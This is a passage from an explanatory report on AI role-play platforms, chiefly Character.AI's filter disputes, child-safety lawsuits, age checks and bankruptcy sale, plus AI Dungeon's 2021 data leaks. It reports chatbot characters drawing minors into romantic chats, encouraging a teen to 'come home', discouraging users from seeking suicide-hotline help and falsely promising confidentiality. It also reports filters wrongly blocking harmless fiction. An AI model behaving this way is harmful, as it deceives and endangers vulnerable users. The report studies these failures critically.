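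The amount of abusive fiction on NovelAI could be quite different from what investigators found on Chub, however. A Chub user can find an abusive scenario by browsing and start it with a click, while a NovelAI user has to write one or get it from someone else. NovelAI's users also pay by subscription, which may discourage people who want to stay anonymous. These are reasons to expect less abusive fiction on NovelAI, but nobody has measured the difference, and the company can't easily do so because it promises not to read or log stories. If NovelAI opens Explore to text, outsiders will be able to examine the stories that people choose to publish.

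## Why did Character.AI refuse to make its filter optional?

Lore founded Chub because of what Character.AI wouldn't allow, but many people stayed on Character.AI and tried to persuade the company to change. Most of them wanted the filter to be on by default, with an option for adults to turn it off. Character.AI refused, and it couldn't blame a supplier, as Latitude had in 2021, because it had developed its own models.

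Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI and opened a public beta in September 2022. By January 2023, so many users were asking for a way to turn off the filter that the company responded in a Reddit post, quoted by PiunikaWeb (2023). It called NSFW "a large umbrella" and said it was still evaluating the boundaries of what it supported, but that pornographic content broke its terms of service and "will not be supported at any point in the future". It also said it was working on a broader range of characters, since villains "should not always be calm and polite".

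That last promise matters because a rude villain isn't pornographic. The company was conceding that its characters were tamer than its main rule required. Users therefore had two different complaints, often made together. Some wanted sexual role-play, which an off switch for the filter would have given them. Others wanted convincing villains and fights, which would have required only a more accurate filter or a model that wrote less tamely.

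The rule on pornography has barely changed. A spokesperson repeated it almost word for word in June 2024, and the guidelines that ConductAtlas captured in 2026 still prohibit "pornographic content, and nudity".

It is less clear how strictly the company enforced the rule at first. In the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) wrote that Character.AI had recently "stripped its app of pornographic content". The company replied that it had never supported such content. Both statements could be accurate, because a company can prohibit something in its terms before it has software that reliably blocks it. If so, people who had written sexual scenes in the early months would have taken an improvement to the filter for a new rule.

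### What happens to a reply

Character.AI has published little about how its filter works. In a 2023 profile of Shazeer, TIME reported that the company used AI moderation to detect sexual conversations in real time, and that its staff had spent some of their first year playing "whack-a-mole" with characters and chats that went too far. According to ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*, the company also builds content restrictions into its models.

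Nerdschalk's *Can You Get Banned From Character AI?*, a 2023 guide that relies heavily on Reddit screenshots, describes the filter interrupting a character's reply partway through. The user then sees the notice about guidelines and false positives. RoboRhythms reproduces the full notice, which also states that the company will "anonymously keep track of Reports to improve the AI".

An interruption partway through a reply is much more noticeable than AI Dungeon's hidden checks, because the user has already started reading. Checking unfinished sentences could also cause more mistakes, because the software has even less context. Repeated checks add more chances for error. If the software checked each reply six times as it was generated, and each check wrongly blocked 1% of harmless text, a harmless reply would have about a 6% chance of being cut off, assuming the errors were independent (1 −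 0.99⁶). The real figure would be lower, since each check would cover much of the same text as the one before.

Nobody outside Character.AI knows whether its filter works this way. The company hasn't disclosed how often the software checks a reply, how much of the earlier conversation it considers, what score triggers a block or how often the blocks are wrong. Users also can't always tell whether the filter affected a reply or the model itself wrote an evasive one.

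### What users asked for

A petition for an NSFW switch passed 20,000 signatures in three months, PiunikaWeb reported in April 2023. Later that year TIME reported 123,000 signatures on a petition to remove the NSFW filters, which may or may not have been the same one. *Make Character.AI Filter free!* (2023), a separate petition from 25 January, collected 2,155. One user took the demand to Shazeer's home in Palo Alto and protested outside with the message "Free the waifus", according to The Decoder. (A waifu is a female character, typically from anime, whom a fan adores.)

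These numbers show that some users cared a great deal, but they don't measure how many wanted an optional filter. Character.AI claimed in 2023 that 3.5 million people chatted with its characters each day, so 123,000 signatures would equal about 3.5% of one day's users. But people can sign without using the service, and most people who would like an optional filter will never sign a petition.

Forum posts aren't a reliable guide to users' opinions either. Nerdschalk reported that moderators had banned people from the company's online communities, in some cases just for suggesting a looser filter. If so, the forums would have understated the opposition, though satisfied users probably posted less too.

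In December 2024 users began protesting against a penalty as well. *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai* (2024) describes a 24-hour chat ban for a user's first "strike", which is given for setting off an especially sensitive part of the filter. The petition threatened a boycott and drew 1,062 signatures. It gives no example of what earned a strike, so it can't show whether the timeout punished many innocent users. The timeout is milder than the bans Latitude imposed in 2021, but a user flagged by mistake still can't chat for a day.

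Users also complained that the filter let graphic violence through but blocked flirting, according to Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Filters Are Ruining Everything*, a blog post based on a Reddit thread. This could happen if the company set a stricter threshold for sex than for violence. That would be consistent with its 2023 statement, in which it ruled out pornography forever but promised nastier villains.

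The filter did sometimes block violence, though. One user told a reporter that it got in the way of "dark things" in role-play, and the company's chief executive later admitted that it might censor blood in a vampire story. The filter seems to have been inconsistent about violence, and ConductAtlas notes that the written rules don't define where fictional violence ends and the prohibited promotion of violence begins.

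### Reasons the company gave, and reasons it didn't

Shazeer stated the rule bluntly to TIME: "If users are looking for porn, they need to do it somewhere else." He was less open about the reasons for it, and the interviewer found him visibly uncomfortable with the subject.

One possible reason is his ambition to put a versatile product "in the hands of billions of people". The site's early characters included travel planners, language tutors and coding instructors. Nerdschalk says the company feared that allowing NSFW chats would attract people who came for nothing else, but it doesn't quote a company statement.

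The fear had some basis. Tong cites figures from the analytics company Similarweb showing that the site sending the most visitors to Character.AI in early 2023 catered to a sexual fetish about being eaten. A service with that reputation would have trouble promoting itself for uses such as practising Italian. But an opt-in setting for sexual content would have kept sexual chats away from language learners. Users could also support their case by quoting Shazeer, who had said of the product, "It's up to individuals to figure out what provides value."

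Character.AI's young audience was probably a stronger reason. The service accepted users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, and TIME considered it clear that a sizable share were teenagers. In July 2025, CNN (2025) found that the company still didn't ask users to prove the birthdate they entered. If the filter had been optional for adults, a 13-year-old could have turned it off by entering a false birth year.

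Even so, Shazeer didn't offer this as his reason in the TIME interview. Asked about his product's growing influence on teenagers, he compared it to AIM, a messaging app the interviewer had used when young. The company emphasized young users' safety more after the first lawsuits over harm to minors were filed in late 2024. That December, its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told Axios that the company wanted an "engaging and safe" platform (*Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024).

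Robo Rhythms reports that users proposed a mature mode for adults who had proved their age with identity documents, and a safer version for everyone else. This would have addressed the objection that teenagers would lie about their age, but it would have given the company sensitive documents to protect and linked real names to accounts that people used for sexual role-play.

App stores may have been another consideration, but the company doesn't appear to have said so. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent recalled that Apple's store rated the app 12+ in 2023. That rating would hardly have allowed explicit sexual content. But the mobile app came out in May 2023, four months after the company had ruled out pornography for good, so the stores could have influenced that decision only if the company was already planning a mobile release.

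The evidence that investors influenced the decision is mostly timing. Tong reported that many leading venture capital firms avoid "vice" industries such as pornography, and that Character.AI closed a large funding round soon after it removed pornographic content. The lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to comment. The company may have removed the content to attract investment, but a growing start-up would have been raising money around then anyway.

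Pressure from advertisers can't explain much of the company's refusal in 2023, because the site carried no advertising and Shazeer hoped to keep it that way. PiunikaWeb found some users who said they would pay a monthly subscription for an unfiltered version, and other chatbot services already sold adult content this way. Character.AI introduced a $9.99 subscription in May 2023, but it offered faster replies and early access to features, not an unfiltered version. The company apparently turned down revenue, which suggests it thought keeping the filter mandatory mattered more than the money.

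Several of these possible reasons had weakened by 2026, but Character.AI kept the rule. Shazeer had returned to Google in 2024. The company no longer had outside investors, according to The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*. It had also barred under-18s from open-ended chat and begun checking ages.

By then Character.AI was courting major film studios and carrying advertising in its app, so it had more than its users to please. Its chief executive described the product as what would result "if Roblox, TikTok, and Wattpad had a baby". Roblox is a games platform popular with children, and many teenagers publish stories on Wattpad. With that strategy, and after lawsuits over minors, the company had little to gain from letting adults turn off the filter, even if every age check worked perfectly.

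### Why did the characters become bland?

In late June 2024 users began complaining that their characters had lost their personalities. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* interviewed a 28-year-old woman who liked to talk to several versions of Astarion, a vampire from the game *Baldur's Gate*. She said that around 22 June they became interchangeable, forgot everything but the last message or two, and kept asking "can I ask you a question" without ever asking one. Another user complained that Juri Han, a character from the *Street Fighter* games, would no longer fight.

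Many users, including some who said they didn't use the site for sex, blamed the filter when fighters wouldn't fight or characters forgot the previous page. Blocking unsuitable replies could explain the first problem, but it wouldn't obviously make a character forget. The forgetting sounds more like the result of a change to the model or to the amount of text the software sends it.

Character.AI told 404 Media that it hadn't made any "major changes". It suggested that some users might have been part of a test, since it was always trying out small adjustments. It had just published a blog post saying it could run its models for less than one cent per hour of conversation. Attempts to save money could have reduced the characters' memory, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

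The Astarion player got unusually good replies for several weeks before the decline, with "fantastic" memory and surprising plot turns. If the company had been testing a better model and then stopped, the ordinary model would have seemed bad to her by comparison. This is a guess, but it fits her account and the company's denial fairly well.

When villains became polite and vampires forgetful, Character.AI never presented the changes as a policy, so users had nothing to appeal against. Users can report a filter notice, but when a villain becomes milder they can only compare experiences with other people, and the company can truthfully reply that those experiences differ.

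### Characters removed for copyright

Users could also lose a character altogether. Many of the most popular characters came from films, games and books whose owners had never given permission, and The Decoder described copyright as a problem for the company in 2023. In July 2025, CNN still listed Disney characters among the app's attractions. Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter that September, and Character.AI removed the characters Disney had named.

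Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* mentions a mass deletion in December 2024, when Character.AI was removing characters for breaking its other rules as well as for copyright reasons. An adult switch would not have prevented either kind of removal. But users who found a favourite character missing often didn't know which rule had caused it, and tended to add the removal to their complaints about censorship.

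The company accepted that this was a problem. In June 2025 its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, promised to be more open about what people could create, to prevent "shadowbans", in which a platform hides someone's work without telling them. Two months later, TechIssuesToday reported that some creators were still finding previously approved characters restricted without a clear explanation.

### A looser filter, then new restrictions

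In his introductory letter to users, Anand went further than the company had before in acknowledging the filter's mistakes. "Too often, the app filters things that are perfectly harmless," he wrote, and he committed to making the filter "less overbearing" that summer. People Matters printed the letter in *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*. Anand told CNN that he enjoyed vampire role-play himself and wanted the system to understand context better.

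According to TechIssuesToday, the company announced in August that it had retrained the filter, which it nicknamed "Bob", to recognise role-play and stop flagging innocent adventure stories. It also made a mode called "Soft Launch" permanent for adults after users pressed for it. TechIssuesToday doesn't explain what this mode permits. The company had evidently accepted that adults could have something minors couldn't, but it didn't extend that principle to pornography.

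No published figures show whether the retrained filter made fewer mistakes. Any goodwill it earned was gone by May 2026, when 404 Media's *Lobotomized* reported a user revolt over several changes. The company had added new filters and content restrictions, age checks that users found invasive, many ads and tighter limits on free use. It had also replaced several popular models with the PipSqueak 2 set, which one user described as generic and more likely to narrate action than take part in dialogue.

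The company's feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. 404 Media's reporter had never seen a group of users so uniformly upset. Most of the comments quoted in the article are about the model's quality, so they don't show how much of the anger was about filtering. The article attributed the changes to the cost of running AI apps and increasing regulation.

Users who had offered to prove their age in exchange for an adult mode now faced age checks without getting one. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs, potential liability from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

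## What did Character.AI change to protect minors?

The legal trouble that Character.AI cited in its bankruptcy began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide earlier that year after months of long, intimate conversations with the company's characters. Garcia also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which Harrison Dupré (2026) calls the company's financial benefactor in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*.

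Garcia argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death. The chat records could do much to settle the first claim, but the second is much harder to prove because no record can show what would have happened to him without the app. The family also said that one character used romantic, urgent language and encouraged him to "come home" to her.

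Character.AI responded to Garcia's lawsuit with new safety measures, introducing the first on the day it was filed. In court, the company argued that free speech law protected what its characters wrote. In May 2025 a judge declined to treat this protection as automatic and let the case go ahead.

Other families then sued, the first by December 2024. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes multiple lawsuits from parents who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. The families settled their cases in January 2026, before any trial.

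Because the cases were settled, no court decided whether the chats were abusive or whether they caused anyone's death. The settlements are poor evidence either way. A company may settle a case it expects to win to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and a grieving family with a strong case may not want to relive the death in front of a jury.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, after the settlements. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that this was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot.

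### How could a filtered service produce sexual chats?

Character.AI faced an accusation of sexual abuse even though it had ruled out pornography for everyone in January 2023 and kept its filter compulsory despite a petition signed by 123,000 people. Parents said it had groomed their children at a time when adult users were complaining that they couldn't write a love scene.

Both complaints could be justified, because a filter that blocks harmless scenes can also miss prohibited ones, as AI Dungeon's did in 2021. With heavy use, these misses add up. As an invented example, if a teenager's romantic role-play would produce 20 rule-breaking replies a day and the filter catches 95% of them, one still gets through each day, or about 30 a month. Each one also becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes another more likely.

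Any classifier that scores one reply at a time would miss the "come home" message, because the words are neither sexual nor violent and a parent might text them to a child. They are alarming only to someone who knows that the user is a child in distress, that "home" is where a fictional character lives, and what he might think he has to do to get there.

Grooming often works the same way. An adult who grooms a child may spend weeks on affection, secrets and jealousy before saying anything explicit, and most of the messages would look innocent on their own. Character.AI's written rule prohibited pornography and nudity, so a character could have told a 14-year-old that she loved him and couldn't bear to share him without breaking it.

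A stricter filter could only have partly addressed Garcia's suit. It would have caught more of the explicit replies, but much of what frightened parents was the relationship with the chatbot, which adult users valued and the company advertised as "AI that feels alive".

### The version for teenagers

On the day of the suit, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later built a separate version of the service for teenagers, with its own model and stricter classifiers. It also added notices for users and reports for parents.

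The separate model for minors makes characters less likely to write replies that need blocking. Classifiers then check the text, using a lower cut-off for blocking than they use for adults. Notices don't change the conversation, so they work only if the teenager acts on them. Reports depend on a parent acting, and the parent may learn of a problem only after it has developed.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner says in its guide for parents that the teenagers' version has restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit. The Commissioner still warns that young people could come across unsuitable content, because anyone can create a character on the service.

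All of this depended on the birthdate a user typed, which the company still didn't check in July 2025. A 14-year-old who entered 1990 as his birth year would have got the adults' model and classifiers, and his parents would probably have received no report. The teenagers most determined to have romantic conversations were presumably also the most likely to lie about their age.

Shortly after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré and her colleagues at Futurism found many Character.AI characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often listed skills in "suicide prevention" and "mental health support", but the characters drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One responded as if offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a real suicide hotline.

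Those profiles would be hard for software to catch. A word filter for "suicide" would flag them along with genuine sources of help, and an exception for "prevention" would let both through. A moderator would have to talk to the character to find out whether it offered genuine help.

The US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups, tested a character that posed as a therapist. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the character's promise: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The promise contains nothing that a filter for sex, violence or self-harm would look for, but it is dangerous because a teenager might believe it, especially one who needs a therapist.

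Jones also cites an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository about grooming and sexual role-play with users who posed as minors. The repository is a catalogue, so this entry probably reports someone else's test and shouldn't count as a separate finding.

The testers rightly set out to provoke harmful responses. Their examples show that the safeguards could fail badly, but not how often an ordinary teenager met such a character or how much the teenagers' version helped. Measuring the version's effect would require holding the same conversations from matching accounts before and after a change and counting the harmful replies per hour.

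More than a year after Character.AI's first measures, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a complaint that the company still lacked parental controls and adequate content filtering, and that it exposed children to chats about violence, sexual assault and self-harm without their parents' knowledge. The allegation about parental controls is consistent with the company's reports for parents, because a parent can see in a report how long a child spent with a character but can't block that character.

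### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first, and less over the following weeks. The announcement came a year after Garcia's suit and one day after two senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

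Character.AI said regulators had asked about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

With that phrase, Character.AI acknowledged a worry that no filter could address. The company had defended its filter for nearly three years against users who wanted it loosened, and had spent one year adding stricter filters for minors. But if the danger is a teenager's attachment to a character, clean conversations could still be harmful, and might be more harmful if they made the teenager want to stay longer. The company didn't say that this had happened, but it acted as though the possibility was serious enough to give up minors' conversations.

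SiliconANGLE reported that the decision affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users, or two million people. The true share may have been higher, since users had been reporting their own ages. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, called the decision "a bold step forward" and hoped it would raise the standard for other companies.

EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* contrasts this with YouTube and Roblox, which limit how long young users stay or what they can see. Character.AI removed its main activity for minors altogether, but they could still use the app to generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old chats. The company also promised them videos, streams and stories with the characters.

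For a teenager who had spent a year talking to one character, being able to reread the chats may have been a painful compromise, because the character would never reply again. Adults who lost Astarion's personality in 2024 could hope that the next update would restore it. The four-week reduction gave teenagers some time to prepare and was kinder than a sudden cut-off, but it also meant that the company kept offering them a service for another month after publicly questioning its effects on them.

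### Why a guided story is easier to control

The main substitute for chat was Stories, in which a young user picks characters and a situation, then makes choices as the plot develops. In a guided story about a haunted hotel, for example, she might choose between opening the cellar door, hiding in the lift and calling for the porter, whereas in an open chat with the ghost she could type anything, including telling it about her parents' divorce or asking whether it loves her.

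The choices make the user's actions much more predictable. The software supplies them, so it can check them before the user sees them, and the user has little opportunity to coax the model towards a forbidden subject or confide in it. The model may still write something unsuitable, so the platform has to check the output, but a story passage that follows from one of these choices is much easier to check than a reply to whatever a lonely 14-year-old has typed.

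If a publisher fixes the whole story in advance, people can check all of it. With three choices at each of six points, a story has 729 possible endings (3⁶) and 1,093 passages, counting the opening. An editor could read them all in a few days. A story that a model writes afresh each time loses this advantage, because the same choice may lead to different text, but it keeps the other advantages.

Stories also end, and a new one starts without the history of the last. In a chat that lasts for months, affection can build up in the text that the software sends to the model, and the model tends to continue in the same tone. A story's plot also gives its characters things to do besides asking about the user's day.

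The change made Character.AI less useful to young writers. Nick Walton had made AI Dungeon popular in 2019 by replacing a menu of options with a box where players could type anything. Character.AI removed most free-form typing for minors and had them choose from menus instead. A 16-year-old working on a fantasy novel, for example, could no longer interview her own villain to find out how he talked, although nobody had claimed that such conversations hurt anyone.

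Kentucky made the opposite objection in its complaint, stressing that the company had removed only the open-ended chats and had not banned minors from the service, so other features that the state considered harmful remained. The objection is weaker against Stories, which directly addresses the danger the state described, but it is a fair warning that a menu can still lead to unpleasant content if the software writes unpleasant options.

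### Guessing who is under 18

Banning minors from chat required age assurance, which the teenagers' version had lacked. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that Character.AI built its own model to estimate users' ages from their activity on the service and other data. According to EMARKETER, one signal was the type of character a user chose to talk to. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combined the model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-verification service.

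In October and November 2025, Character.AI moved anyone its software classified as under 18 to the teenagers' version. After 25 November those users lost open-ended chat, so classification errors became much more serious. An adult misclassified as a teenager in early November got a milder character and a time limit, but in December they couldn't talk to the character at all without correcting the mistake.

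On a site full of cartoon heroes, estimating users' ages from the characters they choose can produce errors. A 35-year-old who likes talking to wizards from children's books would look younger than she is, and a 15-year-old who prefers historical generals might pass for an adult.

If two million of the 20 million users were minors, and the model recognised 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly flag 900,000 adults. The number of minors and both percentages are hypothetical.

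| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million minors | 1,800,000 | 200,000 |
| 18 million adults | 900,000 | 17,100,000 |

One in three flagged users would be an adult, and 200,000 minors would still be chatting. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of those minors, but even more adults would have to prove their age. Asking everyone for ID would avoid much of the guesswork, but millions of adults would have to identify themselves to a company that stores their role-play.

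The age checks were one of adults' complaints in the revolt of May 2026. Some adults had to prove their age to keep what they already had, so their irritation is understandable even if the checks were necessary.

Garcia objected for a different reason, calling the company's age-verification solution "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved" in a statement to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Her criticism was fair, because the company had said which kinds of tools it would use but not how many minors they would miss. That figure would have been more useful to parents than a description of the technology, and outside testers could have checked it by having volunteers of known ages use the service.

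The same article reported that the existing lawsuits were expected to continue, because later changes don't undo earlier harm. The families' suits ended with the January settlements, but the reasoning was right. Six weeks after the ban took effect, Kentucky sued over both what had happened to children before the ban and what the company still offered them.

### What the company blamed for its bankruptcy

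Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Character Technologies wanted to sell, and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made an offer that would keep it going.

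That post blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but the court papers put costs first. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes an application in which the company said it couldn't support itself financially, partly because of those costs and partly because of possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also gives high development costs as the company's explanation, and reports debts of more than $50 million.

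The financial figures don't support very well the idea that lawyers and regulators ruined a healthy business, though the announcement to users could easily be read that way. They don't give much support either to users who might blame the safety changes, which drove away two million teenagers and annoyed many adults.

They come from a declaration by Colin Adams, who was chief executive by then. Adams wrote that the company had struggled to make a profit "at all times". Its revenue, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The table compares this peak with the company's spending on computing. The last column shows what the company would have lost each month if it had always earned peak revenue and paid only for computing.

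| Period | Computing, per month | Smallest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $4.7 million |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $1.7 million |

The first row matters most. For most of 2024, teenagers could chat without limit, and Garcia didn't sue until October. The company still spent at least $8.5 million a month more on computing than it took in. The gap was probably wider, because the company had no advertising in the app until mid-2025 and its subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month.

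Computing costs then fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, partly because hardware became cheaper and the company further trained open-weight models instead of developing its own. But it also paid about $2.5 million a month in salaries and benefits in 2026. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

Revenue from teenagers probably would not have been enough to cover the company's loss in August. If they brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, they would have contributed a tenth of the best month's revenue, or $530,000. They may well have used the app more than adults did, but even half of that month's revenue, $2.65 million, would have covered less than a third of the August loss. Their chats also cost money to run, so the company saved some money when they stopped.

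This calculation leaves out adults who quit because of the age checks or new filters. The parts of the filings that Bot Mutiny quotes don't cite lost users as a cause, but they do mention lost employees, many of whom quit after they "began questioning Character's long-term viability". The reported revenue figures are mostly peaks, so they wouldn't show a fall after November 2025. State attorneys general still cited more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026, about the same as before the ban, though they may have been using an old figure.

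The timing also counts against the safety changes. By the summer of 2025, months before it announced the ban, Character.AI was reportedly considering a sale or new funding because of its costs and legal problems.

Legal costs are a more plausible part of the cause. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called them a contributing factor, but that according to its filings the business was unsustainable even without them. It would be useful to know how much the company spent on lawyers and settlements, since a buyer might accept monthly losses more readily than unlimited liabilities. These costs came from the harm that families and states alleged. If the company had introduced age checks in 2022, it would have spent money on them sooner, but it might have faced fewer of the lawsuits.

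Koebler's conclusion that cutting the quality of the product didn't save Character.AI fits the figures. He also takes the bankruptcy as evidence that the economics of AI don't work, which is more than one company can show. Character.AI offered long conversations to millions of people who mostly paid nothing, and other AI companies have richer customers or owners.

### The auction

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters. In bankruptcy, this kind of opening offer is called a "stalking horse" bid, and it sets a minimum for other bidders to beat. The court approved the rules for the sale on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and the auction was due on 1 December.

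The company announced the next day that the platform had gone to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, called the buyer a mystery company. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, traced it to Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors, which had set it up only in November.

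This sale has two reported prices, and both are correct. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) counted only the cash. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) valued the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The non-cash part must therefore have been worth more than $7.3 million, though the company didn't say in the announcement what it was.

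Disney's $20 million is separate from both figures. It pays for a permanent, non-exclusive licence and some of the company's legal claims, while the new owner keeps the platform. The two deals total more than $52 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

Smirks and Pangs would buy the brand, the apps, the AI models and about 21 million user accounts. The deal excludes under-18s' accounts and their data. That should keep many children's conversations from the buyer, but it again relies on Character.AI's estimate of who is a child. A child's account misclassified as an adult's would presumably be sold with the rest.

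Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, before there was a buyer, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Their notice covered child safety, age checks and users' data. They did not oppose a sale in the notice, but reserved the right to object later.

They had reason to want firm terms, because Character.AI had adopted the ban on open-ended chat as its own policy and a new owner that needed revenue might be tempted to relax it. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but a condition in the court's order would give parents more assurance.

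The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026. If the court approves the sales, the company expects to complete them around the end of that month. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, is entitled to buy the platform.

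## Who can read the stories people write in private?

Character.AI's buyer would also get years of users' chat histories, which would move with the apps. AI Dungeon's players faced a similar loss of privacy in the spring of 2021, when Latitude's staff, a security researcher and a contractor the players had never heard of all had access to their private stories.

These events made privacy a central part of the dispute about filters. Suppose a woman is writing a story about leaving her husband, set in her own town and using real names. If a filter blocks one of her scenes by mistake, she loses a paragraph. If it also sends the scene to a human reviewer, that person learns about her marriage, and correcting the mistake can't undo that. Latitude's April 2021 filter could both block text and send flagged stories to manual review.

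A filter can also keep a record of what it flagged, which someone can read years later even if no one looks at it at the time.

### The flaw in AI Dungeon's servers

On 18 April 2021, eight days before Latitude began testing its filter, a security researcher found that a routine request to AI Dungeon's servers could return other people's unpublished stories. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), the researcher's own report, reports that the servers answered about 1,000 of these requests a minute. The researcher estimated that about 50 million stories were at risk, dating back to December 2019. At 1,000 requests a minute, someone could have copied them all in about five weeks.

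The researcher reported the flaw to Latitude on 19 April, and Latitude fixed it. As far as the company knows, nobody else used it. But the researcher had reported the same flaw before, and it had come back after Latitude fixed it. This time the researcher went public, on 28 April, hoping that players' attention would make the company take security more seriously. Latitude blames the publication on its own delay in telling players, and both explanations could be true.

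The report came out a day after Latitude told players that it was reviewing flagged private stories. The researcher called the reviews a breach of privacy and trust, while admitting that the complaint was ironic in a report about a data breach. Two or three stories would have proved the flaw existed, but the researcher copied hundreds of thousands, and players had to trust that the researcher later deleted them.

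### How many stories were sexual?

The researcher collected all 343,000 adventures that players created in the four days from 15 to 18 April. The analysis excluded multiplayer games, copied adventures and any beyond a player's fifth, as well as opening prompts and everything the AI wrote. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player inputs, or about 21 each.

The researcher then searched the inputs for two kinds of words. A word that people use only in sexual contexts marked the whole adventure as both explicit and NSFW. A word that can be sexual or innocent marked it only as NSFW. By this method, 31.4% of the adventures contained explicit input and 46.3% contained NSFW input.

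The researcher called these figures lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. They would have missed a player who wrote only in euphemisms. Leaving out the AI's text also lowered the figures, since the model could write a graphic scene while the player typed only "I kiss her".

Ambiguous words could also have inflated the NSFW figure. If "breast" was on the list, a single mention of chicken breast would make a whole cooking story count as NSFW. About 28,000 adventures, or 15% of the sample, counted as NSFW only because of words like this. If the researcher did delete the stories, nobody can check how many of these were innocent. The true NSFW share could therefore be higher or lower than 46.3%, while the 31.4% figure is more likely to be an underestimate.

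The researcher also wrote that almost half of AI Dungeon's users were involved with NSFW stories, but the data don't show that, because the percentages count adventures rather than users, and one player could contribute up to five. The exact figure doesn't affect the researcher's main worry, which was that anyone who stole these stories could have blackmailed a great many people.

### The excerpts on 4chan

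On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted roughly 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories to 4chan. Latitude traced them to Taskup, a company it had never hired, and asked OpenAI whether it knew the name.

According to Latitude, OpenAI investigated and found the connection. OpenAI had used an outside company to label examples so that it could better detect sexual text involving children. That company used Taskup, and one of Taskup's contractors had posted the excerpts. Latitude must have known that OpenAI received its players' text, since OpenAI's model was writing the stories, but it says the data was shared for labelling without its knowledge or permission.

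The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one of the players, but it never became public. Latitude says the only personal information it asks players for is an email address, and it thinks this player may have typed real names and places into the story. Removing account names from excerpts would not have protected a player who did that, or the woman writing about her husband.

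The leak also shows that an automatic filter may depend on human readers, because people have to label the passages that train its classifier. Real users' stories provide the most realistic passages. Borderline passages are especially useful, but their writers are also likely to hate the idea of a stranger seeing them. A developer can avoid some of this problem by asking for volunteers or using invented examples, though invented stories may not resemble what people really write.

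OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the labelling company. Latitude says it now requires better data protection from its suppliers. It also says it told players immediately when someone accessed its storage servers in August 2022.

### Why a model needs readable text

Encryption would have prevented some of these problems. It scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it, so a writer's privacy depends on who holds the key. If the platform holds it, encryption protects the stories from a thief who steals the disks, but the platform's staff and software can still read them. In April 2021 AI Dungeon's servers returned readable stories to the researcher, so if the platform encrypted stored stories at the time, it must have had the key.

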